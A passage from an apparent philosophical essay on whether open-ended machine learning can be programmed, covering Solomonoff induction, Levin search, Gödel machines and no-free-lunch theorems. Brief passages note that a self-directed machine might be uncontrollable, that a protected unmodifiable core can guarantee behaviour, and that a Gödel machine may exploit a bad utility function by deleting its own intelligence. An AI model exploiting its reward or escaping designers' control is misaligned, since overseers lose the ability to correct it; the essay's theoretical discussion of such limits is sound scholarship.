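Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* makes a more mathematical argument, which Rapaport (2023) summarizes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. They argue that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. But the brain is a complex system, and no mathematics can predict complex systems well enough for engineering. They conclude that AGI is impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is.

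Complex systems in Landgrebe and Smith's sense are non-ergodic, which means that averaging their behaviour over time and space loses information. They are also non-Markovian, which means that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. In a conversation, for example, what someone says next may depend on a remark from an hour ago or a quarrel from last year, and on what the speakers intend at the moment. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that conversations have no stable distribution from which to draw adequate training data.

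The world a machine has to act in is also full of complex systems. This part of the book comes closest to step 4, because a designer who can't model the surroundings can't work out in advance what an agent should do in them. Landgrebe and Smith want a self-driving car to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which they say is impossible where complex systems are involved.

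Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, replies that the book confuses two meanings of "cannot". The epistemic meaning is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the logical meaning is that there could never be one. Landgrebe and Smith explicitly say they mean the logical one, and cite Turing's 1936 proof as an example. That proof derives a contradiction from assuming that a program can always tell which programs stop, but the two have no comparable derivation. Their wording is often more modest, as when they say that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model".

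Landgrebe and Smith argue that no new mathematics will help. They say it would have to be a bigger advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that leading physicists, among them Feynman and Heisenberg, had ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and says that people before Newton could have said the same about calculus. He also notes that Stefan Thurner and two colleagues, whose textbook on complex systems Landgrebe and Smith cite for their definition, take the opposite view. They write that "complex systems are algorithmic".

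This weakens the claim from the strongest of the four senses of "infeasible" to the weakest. Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that the model they want is beyond present methods. Rapaport doesn't try to show that anyone will find such a model, and his more important reply is that we may not need one.

Following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, he argues that every model leaves things out. A model that included everything would be too detailed to help anyone decide what to do. Someone flying a hot-air balloon doesn't apply the laws of mechanics to each atom of the gas. Engineers built steam engines without a complete analysis of them. A driver has no provably correct model of the traffic. A self-driving car could be worth having if it had fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some of those accidents were of a new kind.

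Landgrebe and Smith reply that approximate models of complex systems are bound to fail because their errors grow exponentially. This is an obstacle to long forecasts. Suppose a prediction of an object's position starts out wrong by one millimetre, and the error doubles every second. After twenty seconds the prediction is off by more than a kilometre. But an agent that looks again every second, and starts each new prediction from what it sees, never has an error of more than two millimetres. Acting in a complex world often requires only short predictions and frequent correction, which is far less than a complete model.

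Looking again doesn't help with tasks where the first mistake is fatal or the consequences take years to appear. A machine that redesigns itself may face many such tasks. For these, Landgrebe and Smith's worry still applies despite Rapaport's reply, but it is a reason to expect failures, not a proof that the machine is impossible.

### What a short grammar can and can't do

All three versions depend on some link between what people can list and what they can program. A simple grammar shows that this link is weaker than it looks. In this grammar, a sentence is either "it rained" or a name, Ann or Bob, followed by "thinks that" and another sentence. The grammar produces "Ann thinks that it rained", "Bob thinks that Ann thinks that it rained", and so on without end. With at most twenty uses of "thinks that", there are 2,097,151 sentences. The rules determine every one of them, although nobody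 has listed them.

So it is false that a programmer can produce only what somebody could list. Step 4, read literally, is also false, because two lines specify the set of sentences, which has no limit on its size.

Roli and colleagues could accept all this, because their objection is that a program lacks the categories it would need, not that there are too many uses. The grammar is an example. However long it runs, it will never produce a sentence about snow, because it can only combine the words it has, and "snow" isn't one of them.

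The spam filter's fixed vocabulary, which excluded "l0ttery", has the same defect. Suppose the programmer replaces the vocabulary with a rule that every run of seven characters in a message is a possible clue, and the filter learns a weight for each one. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^14 possible runs. The programmer hasn't listed "l0ttery" or even thought of it, but the filter can start to learn that it is a sign of spam the first time users mark messages containing it as spam.

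The new category was already one of the 10^14 combinations, but it was new in the sense that neither the programmer nor the program had singled it out until somebody sent the mail. Roli and colleagues would count it as mere combination, but then their principle excludes less than it seems to. A camera that records the brightness of a few million dots has an ontology of dots, yet sharp corners, coconuts and engine blocks all appear as patterns among them. The camera misses whatever leaves no trace in the picture, such as a smell, and the revised filter still can't read spam inside an image. These are limits on scope, but people have limits of the same kind, since they can't see ultraviolet light without an instrument.

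A very short program could print all 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters. They would include a description of every use of a screwdriver that anyone will ever describe in that space. The program would never finish in practice, and its output would be worthless because nothing in it would mark the good ideas. But it shows that "nobody can predefine it", which is a claim about what people know, doesn't imply the mathematical claim that "no algorithm can produce it".

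The premise that uses don't follow from each other doesn't establish that a programmer must be able to list them in advance. It may well be impossible to deduce "cracks coconuts" from "holds paper down", but both uses follow from the block's weight, shape and hardness, together with what paper and coconuts are like. A robot that can hit things with the block and see what happens doesn't have to deduce one use from the other. Lenat's point that a simulator can return only what somebody built into it is relevant here, because a robot hitting a real coconut isn't limited in that way. What the robot later knows depends partly on its program and partly on a world that the programmer never had to describe.

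This does not explain why the robot would try coconuts in the first place, or how it would recognise a useful step before the last one. The problem is serious, and "blind luck" describes many early learning systems fairly. But a system can do better than luck without deducing the answer. A robot that had opened other things might have learned that hard edges are often worth trying. Language models, trained on what people have written about tools, can suggest unusual uses for them that no programmer entered.

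Roli and colleagues also mention a mathematical result by the biologist Robert Rosen, which they compare to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. As they explain it, any formal model of an organism misses some of its behaviour, and although one can always extend the model to cover what it missed, the extensions never end. That is a defect in a finished model, but it is close to the goal of open-ended learning, since an open-ended learner is supposed to keep extending what it can represent. EURISKO did this in a small way when it split one of its own slots. Rosen's result doesn't settle the hard question of how far a program can go on making such extensions without help.

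### Brains meet the same open world

People also live among things whose uses nobody has listed. Nobody is born with a list of a screwdriver's uses, and the genes that build a brain are far older than screwdrivers. Rapaport makes this reply to Landgrebe and Smith, who say that a machine would have to cope with surroundings full of complex systems. He answers that humans have to cope with them too, and do so imperfectly, using incomplete models. He suggests that machines might do the same. If machines had to grow up in human society to acquire human abilities, as Turing proposed for his child machine, they would need a new theory of learning, but Rapaport sees no proof that such a theory is impossible.

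The reply shows that coping with an open world doesn't require a list, so the lack of one can't by itself prevent a machine from coping. Anyone who thinks machines will fail where brains succeed has to name a difference between the two.

Roli and colleagues point to a difference between organisms and algorithms. The parts of an organism produce and maintain each other, and the whole keeps itself going by continual work, which they call organisational closure. Because an organism can fail to keep itself going, some things are good or bad for it, and it acquires goals of its own. An algorithm has nothing at stake, so it "cannot want anything", and without wants it has no affordances and no way to tell what is relevant. On this view, the underlying problem is the lack of wants, and the missing list is a result of it.

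The claim that open-ended learning requires a system to have its own needs is more interesting than the claim about lists, but the paper gives less support for it. Bacteria have organisational closure and will never use a screwdriver, so having needs is not enough for wide scope. The question is whether needs are necessary. The paper's reply to the example of deep learning is that designers choose the program's goal. But a goal supplied by someone else can leave the means entirely open. Someone told to open a coconut could use an engine block, even though the instruction doesn't mention one. The rules of Traveller told EURISKO what counted as winning, and it found a fleet that no one had suggested. A machine might still learn an unlimited range of ways to pursue goals it was given.

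Deutsch would object that a fixed goal rules out ideas, because a thinker may need to change its goal. Scientists do sometimes discover that they have been asking the wrong question. It is less clear that this requires having no fixed goal at all. A physicist may abandon one problem for another while still wanting to understand the world, and that goal is too vague to rule out many ideas.

The inability to list a system's behaviour in advance does matter for making promises about it. Deutsch writes that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it won't eventually think, short of running it. Roli and colleagues warn that a machine that chose its own goals might not be controllable. They add that by definition its goals wouldn't be aligned with ours. That goes too far, since someone who chooses freely can choose what others want, but they are right that a designer couldn't count on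 alignment.

A programmer can still guarantee one behavior without listing everything the system will do. A hospital that can't predict what its spam filter will block could add a line of code outside the filter that delivers all mail from the laboratory, whatever the filter has learned. The guarantee would hold as long as the filter couldn't edit that line, which is why Lenat gave EURISKO a core that its rules couldn't change.

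## Can a finite program have unlimited scope?

A two-line grammar can generate infinitely many sentences about rain, but it can't generate sentences about anything else, and it doesn't learn. A program with unlimited scope would have to be short enough for someone to write and still able to take on any task. Turing's 1936 paper "On Computable Numbers" describes something close to this, a universal machine that can run any program it is given.

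### A machine that runs every program

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. Different tables let it do different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting names. A table can be written as text, so it can go on the tape of another machine. Turing designed the universal Turing machine, whose single fixed table lets it read such a description, followed by an input, and do whatever the described machine would do with that input. An ordinary computer is much the same, but with limited memory.

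Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that this works because one can number all the valid rule tables, and a mechanical procedure recovers any table from its number. The universal machine takes a number and an input, finds the table with that number, and runs it on the input.

The universal machine is a counterexample to step 3, the claim that programming a system means specifying all its behaviour beforehand. Its rules are finite, and their author doesn't have to anticipate chess or spreadsheets. But the machine doesn't learn, because somebody has to supply each program, and in open-ended learning the hard part is finding the programs.

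### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a theoretical method for predicting the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. It applies widely because almost any data can be coded as bits. The method takes every program that a universal machine could run and discards those whose output contradicts the data so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^-l, where l is its length in bits, and the prediction is a weighted vote. M(x) is the sum of 2^-l over all programs whose output begins with the data x. The predicted probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 means the data followed by a 1.

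Suppose the data are 01010101 and, for simplicity, only two programs fit them. One has 10 bits and prints 01 forever. The other has 20 bits and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. The short program gets 1,024 times as much weight as the long one, so the method gives a probability of about 99.9% that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1, the method rules out the short program and uses the long one, and nobody has to have foreseen either pattern.

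If any program generates the sequence, the method's predictions converge on the right bits. If the sequence is partly random, but some program can compute the odds, the predictions converge on those odds with probability 1. Sterkenburg calls this guarantee universal reliability.

The extra prediction error from having to learn is also limited. A predictor's error can be measured in bits, with one bit for giving a 50% chance to what then happened, two bits for giving 25%, and so on. If a weighted mixture of predictors gives one of its members a weight of 2^-100, the mixture's total error never exceeds that member's by more than 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. This is because the mixture always assigns the data at least 2^-100 times the probability that the member does.

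A universal learner is an idealised learner that can learn any computable regularity, given enough time, memory and data. Solomonoff induction is one, and Hall counted it as evidence that unlimited learning is possible. However, Solomonoff induction assumes that the world's patterns are computable. The statistician Schervish, quoted by Sterkenburg, joked that nature may not be limited to what statisticians can compute.

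### Why no computer can carry it out

The first difficulty is discarding the programs that don't fit the data. A program may match the data so far and then run for a million steps without printing anything. No general method can determine whether it will ever print another bit.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no program can give the same guarantee by any method. In Sterkenburg's simplified version of the proof, you take any predictor that a computer can run and check the probability it gives that the next bit is 1. If the probability is more than half, you write down 0, and otherwise 1. Then you show the predictor that bit and repeat. Since the predictor is a program, this recipe is a program too, so the resulting sequence has a computable pattern. Yet the predictor never gives more than a 50% chance to the bit that comes next, so it falls behind by at least one bit at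 every step.

So every predictor that anyone can run misses some computable patterns, including predictors that approximate Solomonoff's. A computer can estimate Solomonoff's probabilities by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimates converge, but nobody can tell how close they are, and the next one may be worse than the last. The computer has to stop at some point to make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's proof applies to it.

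Program lengths also depend on the programming language. A pattern that takes 10 bits in one language might take 1,000 in another, which changes the weights enormously. Defenders answer that the choice of language doesn't matter in the long run, because the predictions converge anyway. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that this answer conflicts with their response to incomputability, which is to use a computable approximation. Putnam's argument shows that such an approximation loses the convergence they rely on.

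Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives any practical guidance. For any existing predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. He thinks designers would do better to ask which inductive biases their learner has. Some offer a preference for short programs as an answer to the no-free-lunch theorems, but that preference is also an inductive bias, and what counts as short depends on the programming language.

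### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended the method from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives an observation and a reward after every action. It weighs every computable way its surroundings might respond, considers every course of action up to some horizon, and takes the first action of the course with the highest expected reward. In effect, it learns to do whatever earns reward, and its definition doesn't specify a task.

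AIXI is no easier to run than Solomonoff induction. Hutter therefore defined a limited version that considers only programs of at most l bits, each running for at most t steps per decision. Schmidhuber (2003) states in *Gödel Machines* that this version needs a long preparatory search through proofs, and then on the order of t × 2^l steps for every decision. With l = 100, the agent might have to run 2^100 programs before each move.

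### Levin search

A computer can actually run the method that Leonid Levin published in 1973, at least in principle. It works on problems where an answer is quick to check, even if it is hard to find, such as splitting a large number into its factors. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, writes it as a short loop:

1. Start with a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of up to log₂ t bits. A program of l bits gets t × 2^-l steps.
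3. Check each output, and stop if it solves the problem.
4. Otherwise, double the budget and start again.

In the round with a budget of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. The search uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the shares never add up to more than the budget.

Levin search gives each run a time limit, so it never gets stuck on a program that runs forever, and it doesn't have to identify which programs those are. If any program solves the problem, Levin search eventually solves it. Levin search is itself a finite program that somebody could write today, and its scope covers every problem whose solution is computable and can be checked quickly.

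The drawback is the time it takes. Suppose the shortest solution has l bits and takes s steps to run and check. It gets enough time only when the budget reaches 2^l × s. The earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so they at most double the total.

For a solution of 100 bits, about twelve characters of ordinary text, the factor 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that carries out 10^18 steps a second would need 1.3 × 10^12 seconds, or about 40,000 years, for that many steps, even if the solution itself needs only a single step. A 60-bit solution would take about a second, and a 110-bit solution about 41 million years. A computer twice as fast could find a solution only one bit longer in the same time, and most useful programs are many thousands of bits long.

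Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids the multiplication. His algorithm spends 10% of its time listing proofs that some program correctly solves the problem within a stated time, 10% working out which of these time limits is lowest for the case at hand, and 80% running the program that currently looks fastest. For large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, if that program's time limit is quick to compute. But the bound also includes a one-off number of extra steps that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and exceeds 10^300 for a proof of 1,000 bits, or about two lines of text. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous", but adds that people have applied Levin search successfully, with some care, despite its own huge factor.

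Solomonoff suggested a more promising remedy in 1985, which Chedid thinks deserves more attention. A machine should build on its earlier solutions, as people do, instead of starting from scratch with every new problem. If it stores those solutions, a new program can refer to them instead of including them in full, which makes the program shorter. Because search time grows exponentially with program length, this can shorten the search enormously.

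For example, suppose a 100-bit solution consists of four 25-bit parts, each of which solves a simpler problem. Finding one part takes about 2^25 steps, or 34 million, if the part runs quickly. If referring to a stored part then takes 5 bits, the full solution shrinks to 20 bits, and finding it takes about another million steps. The total is around 135 million steps, compared with about 10^30 to find the 100-bit solution directly.

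The trick works only if the machine meets the four simpler problems first. If they come in a bad order, or nobody poses them, the machine faces the full 2^100. Turing's plan to teach a child machine therefore makes sense, since a good teacher chooses problems whose solutions the machine can find now and use later. EURISKO got some of the same benefit when Lenat split its rules into smaller pieces. Neither example shows that a machine can keep choosing good intermediate problems for itself indefinitely.

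### A machine that must prove its improvements

Levin search never improves itself, since its loop stays the same however many problems it solves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software, including the part that looks for rewrites. It makes a rewrite only after proving that the change will help.

At the start, the designer has to supply a proof searcher and an ordinary problem-solving program, so that the machine can act in the meantime. The machine also needs a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, and axioms, the statements from which its proofs begin. The axioms describe what each instruction does to the hardware, what the initial software is, what resources computing uses, and what is known about the surroundings. The axioms about the surroundings can be very weak. They may specify only that the surroundings follow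 some computable probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to list any tasks.

The proof searcher then produces pairs of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than carrying on with the old software. Carrying on includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so a proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. When the machine finds such a proof, it switches to the new software.

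This differs from EURISKO, which changed its rules first and scored them afterwards. A Gödel machine can't simply adopt an easier goal, because it uses its present utility function to evaluate any proposal to replace that function. But it can still exploit a badly chosen utility function. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one action forever brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its intelligence, including the proof searcher.

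### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some proofs should be easy, because the machine only needs to prove that a rewrite has higher utility than the alternative, not calculate its exact utility. If a rewrite makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast with negligible overhead, a short proof may be enough.

But the search for proofs generally takes a lot of computation. The initial searcher is a variant of Levin search that tries short programs for writing proofs. If the shortest program that writes a useful proof has 100 bits, the search again takes 40,000 years. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will find some easier improvements early and use them to speed up its own search, which might reduce the huge factors. There is no guarantee that it will find these first improvements in a practical amount of time.

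The improvements that matter most for learning may be especially hard to prove. Suppose somebody invents a new way to recognise faces in photographs. Whether it beats the old way depends on what faces and photographs are like, and the machine can deduce very little about that from general axioms about computable surroundings. It can use its observations as facts in its proofs, but it would still have to deduce from them that the new method will do better over the rest of the machine's lifetime. An engineer would instead try both methods on a few thousand photographs and keep the better one.

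Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a further limit, even for a machine with unlimited time. It states that any consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose axioms can be listed mechanically, leaves some true statements unprovable. So some rewrites may be improvements that the machine can't prove from its axioms, and it has to ignore them. Schmidhuber accepts this and adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine would never prove any rewrite useful, and so would never improve.

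Yampolskiy raises two more obstacles to self-improvement. One is Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it has some interesting property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. Schmidhuber answers that his machine needs a proof about only one particular rewrite over a limited lifetime, not about all possible programs, and that it skips the cases it can't decide. His answer seems logically right to me, since Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs, but it doesn't make those proofs any shorter.

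The other obstacle is Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. So a machine whose successor will act on proofs from the same axioms can't show in general that those proofs can be trusted. It can still approve a rewrite whose effects it can work out directly.

Schmidhuber's weakest argument is that these limits shouldn't worry anyone because, if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". People constantly adopt improvements without proving them, by trying them out and going back if they fail. Schmidhuber's own earlier success-story algorithm did this, undoing any change to itself that hadn't been followed by faster rewards. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and the later Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs with tests.

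### The list that no program can write

Keller (2023) argues in *Artificial, But Not Intelligent* that no algorithm can be a general learner, however much time it has. He uses a diagonal argument, as Putnam's proof does, about total computable functions, which are rules that a program can follow to give an answer for every whole number.

Suppose a program could list all of these functions as P1, P2, P3 and so on. We can then define a new function f that takes a number n, applies the nth function on the list to n, and adds 1. If P1 always gives 0, P2 doubles its input and P3 squares it, then f(1) = 0 + 1 = 1, f(2) = 4 + 1 = 5 and f(3) = 9 + 1 = 10. Since f differs from the nth function at n, it isn't on the list. But f is computable and always gives an answer, so a complete list would have to include it, which means no program can list all of these functions.

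Keller then treats a learner as a program that writes such a list. One can number every possible set of training data, and the learner turns each set into a program. If all of these programs always give an answer, the learner has listed some total computable functions and must have missed others. He calls the missed functions its blind spots. A different learner could cover a given blind spot but would have one of its own.

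The proof is correct, but a learner doesn't need the complete list. We can attach a clock to every program, so that it answers 0 if it hasn't finished after 10^100 steps per digit of the input. A computer can list all these clocked programs, and each one always gives an answer. The list contains every function that a program can compute within the limit, which is more than any physical computer will ever have time for. Keller's function f still isn't on it, but only because computing f takes longer than the clock allows. A learner that could reach everything on this list would not have strictly unbounded scope, because its limit would be fixed beforehand, but that limit would never matter in practice.

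One can also drop the requirement that every program give an answer. The universal machine's list contains all programs, including those that run forever. The diagonal trick fails on this list because if the nth program never finishes on n, there is no answer to add 1 to. Keller acknowledges this option but regards a program that may never finish as faulty. Human programmers often write such programs by accident and then fix them. Dropping the requirement still doesn't make universal prediction possible, because Putnam's proof covers every predictor that a computer can run.

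Keller thinks people do better than algorithms because they do mathematics and write programs, and no general algorithm exists for either. But nobody has shown that people can solve every case. A mathematician who proves that one program stops hasn't found a method that works for all programs, and an algorithm may prove the same thing. A person would also fail Putnam's test if somebody could predict their guesses and always chose the opposite bit.

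His conclusion also allows for open-ended learning by machines, but limits which kind of machine can do it. He thinks building a machine with general intelligence should be technically possible, and might even be simple, if some physical process outside the algorithm's control kept changing the algorithm. Such a machine would be slow and make mistakes, and nobody could fully predict its behavior.

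### What remains infeasible

If "programming" open-ended learning means writing the learner, the claim that it is logically impossible fails. Solomonoff's formula and Levin search are short and consistent, and neither contains a list of tasks. But Levin search needs a test for a correct answer, which limits its scope. It could look for the factors of a number but not, in Deutsch's view, for an explanation of dark matter.

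No program can meet the more demanding goal of being guaranteed to learn every computable pattern, but Step 1 of the argument doesn't obviously require that guarantee. Putnam's proof runs the system and reverses its predictions to construct a sequence it can't learn. A self-improving system has to learn what its next improvement needs, and it is hard to see why that would ever include such a sequence. The system might also fail to learn some ordinary patterns, but Putnam's proof gives no reason to expect this.

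Guarantees are harder to obtain. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of theorems and conjectures and group those of Gödel, Turing, Rice and Löb as limits on deduction. They conclude that such limits rule out a 100% guarantee of security. This is a serious problem for a system that may turn into any program, but the limits don't prevent a proof about a particular program or about a protected core like EURISKO's.

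Intractability is the most serious objection to the methods described here, but it applies to searches that start with no prior knowledge and try programs in order of length. Such a search would take 40,000 years, but other methods can be faster. People write programs far longer than 100 bits every day without trying all the shorter ones, because experience, training and perhaps evolution have given them a sense of which programs to try first. A machine would need similar guidance. Levin search divides its time among programs, so guidance that helps it reach some programs sooner must make it reach others later.

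## Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out a general learner?

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that learning from examples involves a trade-off much like the one in Levin search. Averaged over all possible problems, every learner is only as accurate as guessing, so a learner that beats guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others. Several AI researchers have cited the theorem as a reason to think that no machine or person can be a general learner.

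### Five labelled messages and three unlabelled ones

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), the theorem assumes that every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely and that all mistakes are equally bad. It also assumes that a learner is scored only on inputs missing from the training data, so it gets no credit for remembering answers.

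A small spam filter can show how the theorem works. It records whether a message's sender is unknown, whether the message contains a link, and whether it contains the word "lottery". These three yes-or-no facts give eight kinds of message, and a user has labelled five of them. The user labelled three kinds from known senders as inbox: those with neither a link nor "lottery", those with only a link, and those with only "lottery". The user labelled messages from unknown senders without a link as spam, with or without "lottery".

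The filter hasn't yet seen these three kinds:

- a known sender, with a link and "lottery"
- an unknown sender, with a link only
- an unknown sender, with a link and "lottery"

Each of the three emails could be spam or not, so there are eight ways to label them. Learner A uses the rule "spam means an unknown sender", which fits all five labels, so it predicts inbox, spam, spam. Learner B predicts the opposite for each email.

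| True labels of the three | Shortest rule for spam | Weight | A's correct answers | B's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inbox, spam, spam | unknown sender | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| inbox, inbox, inbox | unknown sender and no link | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| inbox, spam, inbox | unknown sender, and no link or no "lottery" | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| inbox, inbox, spam | unknown sender, and no link or "lottery" | 8 | 2 | 1 |
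| spam, spam, spam | unknown sender, or both link and "lottery" | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| spam, inbox, spam | unknown sender and no link, or link and "lottery" | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| spam, inbox, inbox | unknown sender and no link, or known sender with both | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| spam, spam, inbox | unknown sender without both, or known sender with both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without the weights, each learner gets 12 of 24 answers right. Any other learner would too, because each of its predictions is right in four rows and wrong in four.

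Now suppose that simple rules are more likely than complicated ones. The weights in the table halve with each extra fact needed to state the rule, much as Solomonoff's weights halve with each extra bit of program. With these weights, the same learners average about 70% for A and about 30% for B.

If all labellings are equally likely, the five known labels contain no information about the other three, so all learners are equally good at predicting them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that someone in such a world who had seen a million 1s in a row would still have to give even odds on the next digit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier analysis that calls this assumption the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible".

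A weaker version of the theorem doesn't need this assumption. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. For A, that problem is the seventh row of the table, where B gets everything right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is the valid lesson of the theorem. Like Putnam's proof, the weaker version rules out a learner that succeeds at everything. But it would hold even for a learner that failed on only one problem in a trillion, so it doesn't limit how wide a learner's scope can be.

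### From bias to narrowness

The theorem seems to support the argument from inductive bias that Hall reported in 2007. If a learner needs a bias to beat guessing, and a strong bias to learn quickly, then its scope must be narrow, so no useful learner is general.

François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, used the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. In passages quoted in MIRI's reply, he concludes from it that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He writes that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to use its eight arms. If intelligence always depends on a particular body, upbringing and set of problems, nobody can increase it without limit by improving the brain alone.

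The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the point in the same year, writing that "Superintelligence is a free lunch, and there are no free lunches" (quoted in the online book *Intelligence is not Artificial*). In his view, a mutation that makes an organism fitter for one environment makes it less fit for others, and getting better at one kind of thinking may similarly make a person worse at other kinds.

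The argument that a biased learner must be narrow confuses two kinds of bias. One kind is a restriction, which makes some patterns impossible to learn. A filter that adds up weights for a link and the word "lottery" can never learn that a message is spam only when it contains exactly one of them, because no choice of weights gives that result. The other kind is a preference, which only determines what the learner tries first. Learner A can represent all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds of message, but it starts with the simplest rule that fits. If the user then labels as spam a message from a known sender that contains both a link and "lottery", A replaces its rule with "unknown sender, or both link and 'lottery'".

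Restrictions and preferences both satisfy the theorem, since both make a learner better at some problems than at others. Only a restriction removes anything from the learner's scope. A preference slows the learner down on patterns it treats as unlikely, although a strong enough preference can slow it down so much that the practical effect is the same as a restriction. The theorem doesn't determine how much of a learner's bias is of each kind or how long the delays are, because both depend on the learner.

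### Yudkowsky's coins

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, which MIRI published in December 2017, compares several ways of predicting a coin that may not be fair. The simplest is to give heads a 73% chance before every flip. This is ideal for a coin that comes up heads 73% of the time, but for any other coin it stays wrong however many times the coin is flipped.

Laplace's rule of succession is more flexible. After M heads and N tails, it predicts heads on the next flip with probability (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). It therefore starts at 50%, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it predicts 151/227, or about 67%. With the 73% coin, it does nearly as well as the fixed prediction after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn any other frequency. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, it can't recognise the pattern and keeps predicting about 50%. A person soon sees the alternation, and Solomonoff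 induction would find any pattern that a short program can generate.

Yudkowsky concludes that some predictors can be more general than others even though none does best in every possible world. Each predictor in his series can predict more real-world patterns than the one before it. He adds that the more general predictors don't do much worse even in a completely random world.

A calculation supports him. If we again measure error in bits, a 50% prediction has an error of one bit per flip. Over 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule is never more than about 5 bits worse than always predicting 50%, and if the coin comes up heads 730 times, it is about 154 bits better. The rule does slightly worse on a huge number of patternless sequences and gains most on a much smaller number that have a pattern.

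A learner using the same rule can recover from a strong bias. Yudkowsky suggests that the part of the brain that controls movement may work like a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Given a coin that comes up heads 7% of the time, this predictor would still estimate the chance of heads at 13% after 1,000 flips, but at under 8% after 10,000. The brain area may instead be more like the fixed 73% prediction, and never adapt to an octopus's arms. He treats this as an open empirical question and doubts that it matters much, since people with suitable controls have learned to fly aeroplanes.

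Yudkowsky also has a useful test for such arguments, which is to ask why they don't rule out the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Hoel's trade-off fails this test because humans may have lost some abilities that chimpanzees still have, but they have gained far more, including the ability to survive on the Moon. Yudkowsky grants that this generality has a limit, since people would stop functioning in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but we don't live in such a universe.

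### Wolpert's answer

This reply assumes that the world contains patterns. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends this assumption as very weak, because Solomonoff induction needs only some structure in the world, and nobody has to specify what kind.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that he never claimed all problems are equally likely, and that he uses the assumption as a tool for comparing learners. A learner's expected score is the sum, over all possible problems, of each problem's probability times the learner's score on it. The score therefore depends on how well the learner matches the problems it meets. Showing that some problems are more likely than others doesn't justify a particular learner, because the likely ones might suit a different learner. In the spam example, B would win if complicated rules were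 more likely. A preference for short programs is also an assumption about which problems are likely.

Testing doesn't avoid the need for assumptions either. A standard way to choose between learning methods is cross-validation, where you hold back part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the one that does best on the part held back. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst. He shows that the two perform equally well on average over all possible problems, but adds that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation.

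He also points out that a scientist's use of tests to choose between learning methods is itself a learning method. The same applies to self-improvement. A machine could keep replacing its learning procedure with whichever new version did best on its tests, until none of the original was left. But the whole process, including the tests, would have had a bias from the start. If that bias was a restriction, such as a test that could never reward some kinds of ability, no amount of self-improvement would remove it.

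Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. He demands that users of a learner justify their assumptions about which problems are likely, but he hasn't justified treating all problems alike, or even shown that it makes sense to assign probabilities to possible worlds. They also note that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that the user considers reasonable. One can show that such an algorithm makes good use of whatever candidates it is given, without claiming that it works well in every world.

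I think Wolpert is right that nobody can prove without assumptions that a learner will work. But this limits programming only if programming means guaranteeing what a system will do. A general learner could work well in our world even if its builders couldn't prove beforehand that it would. Whether it could work depends on how much structure the world has and whether one bias can exploit that structure in many fields.

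### How simple is the world?

Goldblum and colleagues investigate this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces given data. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because the shortest way to produce them is to write them out.

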